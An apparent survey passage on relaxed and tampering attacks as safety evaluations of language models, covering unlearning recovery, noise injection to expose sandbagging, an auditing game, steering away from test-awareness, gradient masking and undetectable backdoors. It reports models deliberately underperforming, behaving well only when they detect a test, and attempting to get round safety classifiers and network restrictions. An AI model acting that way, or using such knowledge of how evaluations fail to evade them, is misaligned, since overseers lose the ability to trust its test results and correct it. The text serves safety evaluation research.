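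Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of these trained defences to training on fixed or weak attacks. They note that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness when the adversary optimises its attacks during training, but only against the kinds of attack it searches. CAT and LAT optimise attacks during training, so they might withstand adaptive attackers better than circuit breakers did. But they search over perturbed states, while a real attacker searches over text, so the robustness they provide may not extend to text attacks.

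The tests by Hu and colleagues are partly independent. Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn worked on both CAT and DAT, so the poor CAT result comes in part from CAT's own developers. Hu and colleagues are a different team from the developers of LAT and MixAT, but they have a competing method to promote.

### Use by developers of frontier models

These studies don't show whether developers of the most capable models train them against perturbed embeddings or activations. The experiments use models with open weights. The largest in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the largest trained with LAT has 14 billion. Methods that work at this size may need different settings, or have different side effects, on much larger models.

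Where the researchers work is weak evidence of which methods their employers use. One of Sheshadri's co-authors worked at Anthropic, but that doesn't mean Anthropic trains its released models with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their public chat model as a demonstration of one technique, not as a product. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on the study by Nasr and colleagues, which shows an interest in testing defences but not which defences those companies use. A developer's own account of training a named model with LAT would be better evidence, ideally with results from the same model trained without it.

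## Relaxed attacks as tests of a model, and what they cannot show

Developers can also use relaxed attacks to test a model without training on them. Testing doesn't change the released model, so it can't make the model refuse more often or become less capable, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent investigating it. But the evaluator still has to work out what an attack on the model's internals implies about its behaviour on real inputs.

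### What success and failure imply

A relaxed attack can succeed because the network contains a harmful behaviour that some real input would also trigger. It can also succeed when the network contains the behaviour but no real input triggers it. The attack may also create the behaviour, as an unlimited edit to the last hidden layer can.

An evaluator can partly rule out that the edit itself created the behaviour by using the same edit for many questions. On a test with four possible answers, an edit that only forces the answer "B" scores about 25%, so an edit that scores 60% must be drawing on knowledge in the network.

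A failed attack shows only that this search found nothing with this radius, number of steps and target. It is stronger evidence that the model lacks the flaw the more often the same attack succeeds on models that have it.

Suppose 10% of models have a flaw that some real input can trigger. The table shows how the results of three imaginary tests would change that figure.

| Test | Flawed models it breaks | Sound models it breaks | Chance of a flaw after success | Chance of a flaw after failure |
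|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-space attack | 20% | 0% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Relaxed attack with a limit | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Relaxed attack without a limit | 100% | 100% | 10% | It never fails |

A successful input-space attack proves that the model has the flaw, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Failure of a limited relaxed attack is stronger evidence that the flaw is absent. An unlimited relaxed attack breaks every model, so its result provides no evidence either way. In practice, nobody knows how often each attack succeeds on models with and without the flaw, and the only way to estimate this is to run relaxed and input-space attacks on the same models.

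### Tampering with unlearned models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows a principle from safety engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than it will ever carry. A tampering attack changes a model's activations or weights, which an ordinary user of a closed model can't do.

They used eight methods to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B, and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. With one published model, this gave 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on each. Five changed only the prompt, including GCG, PAIR and a human-written prompt. The other six were tampering attacks:

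- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the hidden activations
- pruning, which removes the weights that seem to matter least
- fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning a small set of added weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Every attack had to work for any question. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the best version from each method. Random guessing would score 25%.

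| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% |
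| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% |

Most of these methods seem to have removed the knowledge when tested only with prompts. Tampering brought back most of it for every method except TAR, which was designed to resist tampering. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluent text, so their resistance is of little use. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't make it more resistant in this test.

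The knowledge also came back quickly. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

This result applies directly to models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. When people can reach a model only through prompts, the result matters only if the effects of tampering predict what prompts can do.

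### How well tampering predicted attacks through the prompt

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering gives a cautious estimate, meaning one at least as bad as the worst prompt attack. They also tested whether models that are easier to tamper with are easier to attack through the prompt.

Tampering usually gave a cautious estimate of how well other attacks would do. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so the estimate was too low for the other five.

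But a cautious estimate can be much too high. For representation rerouting, tampering raised accuracy to 66%, while the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%. Either much better prompts remain undiscovered, or no prompt could close most of the gap. The experiment can't show which is true, because it can compare tampering only with known prompt attacks.

The evidence on ranking is weaker. Success with perturbed embeddings, perturbed activations, pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning was positively correlated with success through the prompt. Correlations with the private attack's success were lower, and clear only for pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning. Most of the 65 models are also snapshots from eight training runs on one base model, so they vary less than 65 separately trained models would. Che and colleagues therefore don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

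They also tried to predict each model's worst result from any prompt attack using the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Allowing tampering attacks raised the share of variation between models that the predictions accounted for from about 59% to 69%, a modest gain.

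Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. This suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses, which is the main reason to hope that a relaxed attack can stand in for an unknown real one.

The results for jailbreaks were similar but less certain. Che and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Tampering results correlated well with those of a private attack that works over several turns of conversation, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation with the standard prompt attacks.

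### Adding noise to expose hidden ability

The biology tests checked for knowledge that developers had tried to remove. A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who doesn't know how the model decides to underperform has no obvious target for an attack, but random damage to the model might disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the ability.

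Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea. They added random numbers to a model's weights, starting with very small ones and increasing their size in 100 steps. They did this five times with different random numbers, and ran the test on each damaged model. Their measure is the improvement ratio:

$$\phi=\frac{\text{best score of any damaged model}}{\text{score of the undamaged model}}$$

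Noise should rarely improve a model that is already performing as well as it can, so its ratio should stay close to 1. The table gives some of the results. A password-locked model underperforms unless the prompt contains a password. Mistral Large was not instructed to underperform, but was given a developer's note implying that a high score would prevent its deployment.

| Model | Cause of underperformance | Test | Ratio when not sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging |
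|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | Dangerous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | MMLU | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Password lock | Dangerous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Incentive in a note | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

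The ratio was higher for the sandbagging model in every pairing of model and test. Two of the damaged versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 mathematics problems, up from about 67%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive. The comparison in the last row used the same set-up with a note that favoured a high score, so the set-up alone doesn't explain the gain. A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones with 96.2% accuracy, including on models it hadn't been trained on.

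Luck inflates these ratios because they use the best of about 500 damaged models. If runs on a 100-question test were independent, each with a true accuracy of 50%, the best of 500 would score about 65%, a ratio of 1.3 with no real improvement. Actual runs share the same questions and much of the same model, so luck adds less than this, and the average ratio for the ordinary models never exceeded 1.14.

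A very high ratio can also come from a very low starting score. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly might score 5% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. If noise makes it answer at random, it scores 25% and the ratio is 5, although the model has shown no knowledge. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because those questions aren't multiple choice.

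### A harder test of noise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with models built to defeat a detector, unlike those that Tice and colleagues studied. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find those two. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tests, and the other, Oak, did so only on computer-security challenges. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

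The blue team lost the contest. Without permission to train the models, it classified one of the five correctly, missing Cedar and accusing all three harmless models. It didn't use noise at the time, but the researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were which.

The average improvement ratio was 1.094 where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't. The difference is statistically significant, but the standard deviations were large (0.116 and 0.076). If the ratios are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise can't reliably distinguish deliberate underperformance from a harmless failure to elicit a model's full ability. They had seen ratios of about 2 in models merely instructed to underperform.

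The low ratios may partly reflect how well the sandbaggers imitated a competent smaller model. If a model that could score 75% imitates one that scores 50%, even full recovery gives a ratio of only 1.5. Training on harder tests may also make the ability more fragile, so that noise destroys both the sandbagging and the ability it hides.

Other results with noise are mixed too. In one experiment in the forum post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, adding noise was "surprisingly ineffective", though its author suspected that better algorithms would help. The post also notes that noise often makes a model produce false information, so an evaluator can't assume that what a model reveals under noise is true.

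Fine-tuning worked much better than noise in the contest. Training on one correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers on that test. But it also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points. On the security challenges, it raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training probably taught the model something new as well as bringing out ability it already had. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing possible sandbagging, since that doesn't require knowing whether a model was sandbagging.

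Oak also shows how a negative result can mislead. The blue team at first correctly suspected that Oak was sandbagging. It then trained Oak on two other kinds of task, saw no improvement on the security challenges, and lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging to 49%. This training couldn't expose the sandbagging because Oak underperformed on only one kind of task, which the team ran out of time to train on.

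Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and their developers had trained them directly to underperform. A model that decides for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because it may have to reason about the decision in writing. It might also resist the training.

### Steering a model away from the thought of a test

A related problem is a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Ideally, the test would look exactly like real use, but capable models can detect small signs that it is artificial. The relaxed alternative is to keep the artificial test and change the activations that represent "this is a test". As with a pseudo-input, the evaluator specifies a condition, here that the model treats the situation as real use, without building a situation that meets it.

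The simplest way to do this is to find a direction for being tested in the same way as the refusal direction, but from one set of prompts that look like tests and another that look like real use. If v̂ is that direction with length 1, the evaluator changes each activation vector h during the test to

$$h'=h-\alpha\hat v$$

where α sets the strength. Suppose activations along v̂ average 5 on tests and 1 in real use. An α of 4 moves a typical test to the level of real use. An α of 8 moves it to −3, which neither kind of prompt normally produces, so the model's behaviour there may not resemble its behaviour in either.

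Anthropic has used tests of this kind on several of its models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting that model's representations of being tested led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect than in earlier models on deception and on leaving out important information, but still called the overall effect modest.

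Anthropic offers two explanations for the result on Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. In that case, it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker, and the steering has damaged its judgement. Thezvi says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to steer the model on real users' misuse attempts that it doesn't mistake for tests. If it becomes more compliant there too, damaged judgement is the better explanation.

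An evaluator also needs to know whether the behaviour changed because of what v̂ represents or merely because adding a vector disturbed the activations. A natural control is to add random vectors of the same length, as Casper and colleagues did in their tests of LAT. If random vectors increase misuse as much as v̂ does, the change has nothing to do with the representation of being tested.

The opposite error is also possible, because steering might not remove the model's awareness that it is being tested. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had less effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. If behaviour doesn't change under steering, the model may behave the same way in real use, or it may still have been aware of the test.

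This matters more as models get better at recognising tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, and that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable from its internal representations. Anthropic says this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, argues that the Opus 4.8 card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It also says that the models grading the results are largely from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

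Monitoring a model in real use provides a check that doesn't depend on steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes such monitoring of the model's work inside the company. It found occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses it covered. It found no sandbagging or evasion of oversight. This kind of monitoring covers realistic conditions, but only those that have already occurred, and it can miss behaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise.

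Steering also tests only the condition the evaluator has thought of. A model that misbehaves only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048 would behave well even if steering made it fully treat the test as real use, because the input would not contain the factors.

### When the search itself is misled

An attack can fail on a vulnerable model because the gradient gives the adversary no useful direction. This is called gradient masking, and a developer can cause it without meaning to.

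Suppose a model refuses with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-kz}}$$

where z is an internal score that the adversary can change. The model is more likely to comply than refuse once z falls below 0. At z = 1 and k = 1, the gradient of p with respect to z is about 0.2, so the adversary can see that lowering z helps. If training raises k to 100, p is so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds the gradient to 0. PGD then has nothing to follow and reports failure. But the adversary still has to lower z by only 1 to reach the point where the model complies, exactly as before. An adversary that follows z instead of p would find the weakness at once.

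Several checks can reveal masking, although none of them rules it out:

- **Remove the limit on the perturbation.** An unlimited attack on the activations should nearly always succeed, so if it fails, the search is probably at fault. The embedding attacks by Xhonneux and colleagues passed this check.
- **Compare a weak attack with a strong one.** If a single large step works better than many small ones, the small steps are probably following a misleading gradient.
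- **Use an attack that needs no gradient.** If it finds failures within the same limits, the gradient attack missed them.
- **Build the attack on another model.** An attack that transfers successfully shows that the weakness was there all along.

The results for R2D2 show why these checks can be hard to interpret. R2D2 stopped GCG, which uses gradients, but not persuasive rewordings. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had truly learned to resist GCG's strange suffixes and nothing else, because GCG doesn't search over rewordings.

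Gradient masking doesn't affect noise attacks because they don't use gradients, but noise is a much weaker search because random changes mostly cancel out. Fine-tuning does use gradients, and evaluators need to vary it too. Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks that Che and colleagues tried on TAR had much effect, so an evaluator who had tried only the other eight would have overrated its resistance. Training can also make a model's internal states misleading to anyone who reads or edits them.

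### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better searches can overcome gradient masking, but cryptography can hide some failures from every efficient search. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that a customer can't detect.

Their construction for a customer who can only query the model uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a reasonable time. The developer can add a signature check to any model. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves as usual. To trigger the backdoor, the customer would have to forge a signature.

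A customer with access to the weights might notice the signature check, or use a latent attack to force it to return "valid". Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a stronger construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to particular methods that compute random features of the input and then learn from them. The dishonest developer follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

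Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test, including a relaxed attack, can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A latent attack may well succeed on the backdoored model, but it will succeed about as often on an honestly trained one, so neither success nor failure is evidence of whether a model has a backdoor.

The result assumes a developer who plants the backdoor deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. The construction that is undetectable even with full access covers learning from random features, and doesn't automatically extend to language models. Backdoors that come from poisoned training data, like the trojans in Casper and colleagues' experiments, may be easier to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. An undetectable backdoor may also still be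 removable. Goldwasser and others followed up in 2025 with a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, the approach Taylor and colleagues recommend for sandbagging.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which Christiano co-wrote, studies when a defence is possible. An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different output on one trigger input and behaves the same almost everywhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to find it in advance. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random.

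Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance to detect it. Suppose the defender can learn a copy of the original function from examples, and the copy is right on 99% of random inputs. The copy will predict the original output for a random trigger 99% of the time, so the defender can notice that the altered function's output is different. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of the 1% of inputs where the copy is wrong.

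With unlimited computation, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With limited computation, defence is strictly easier than learning, so some classes that can't be learned efficiently can still be defended. But classes rich enough to allow obfuscation can't be defended. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can tell from its code how it works.

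These results assume random triggers. The impossibility result still holds if attackers choose their triggers, since they could choose at random, but the positive results may not, because a defence that recognises random triggers can fail against a carefully chosen one. The impossibility result also concerns the worst function in a class. Large neural networks can in principle represent obfuscated programs, but that doesn't show that training produces them. A defence could fail on networks that represent such programs and still work on the ones developers train.
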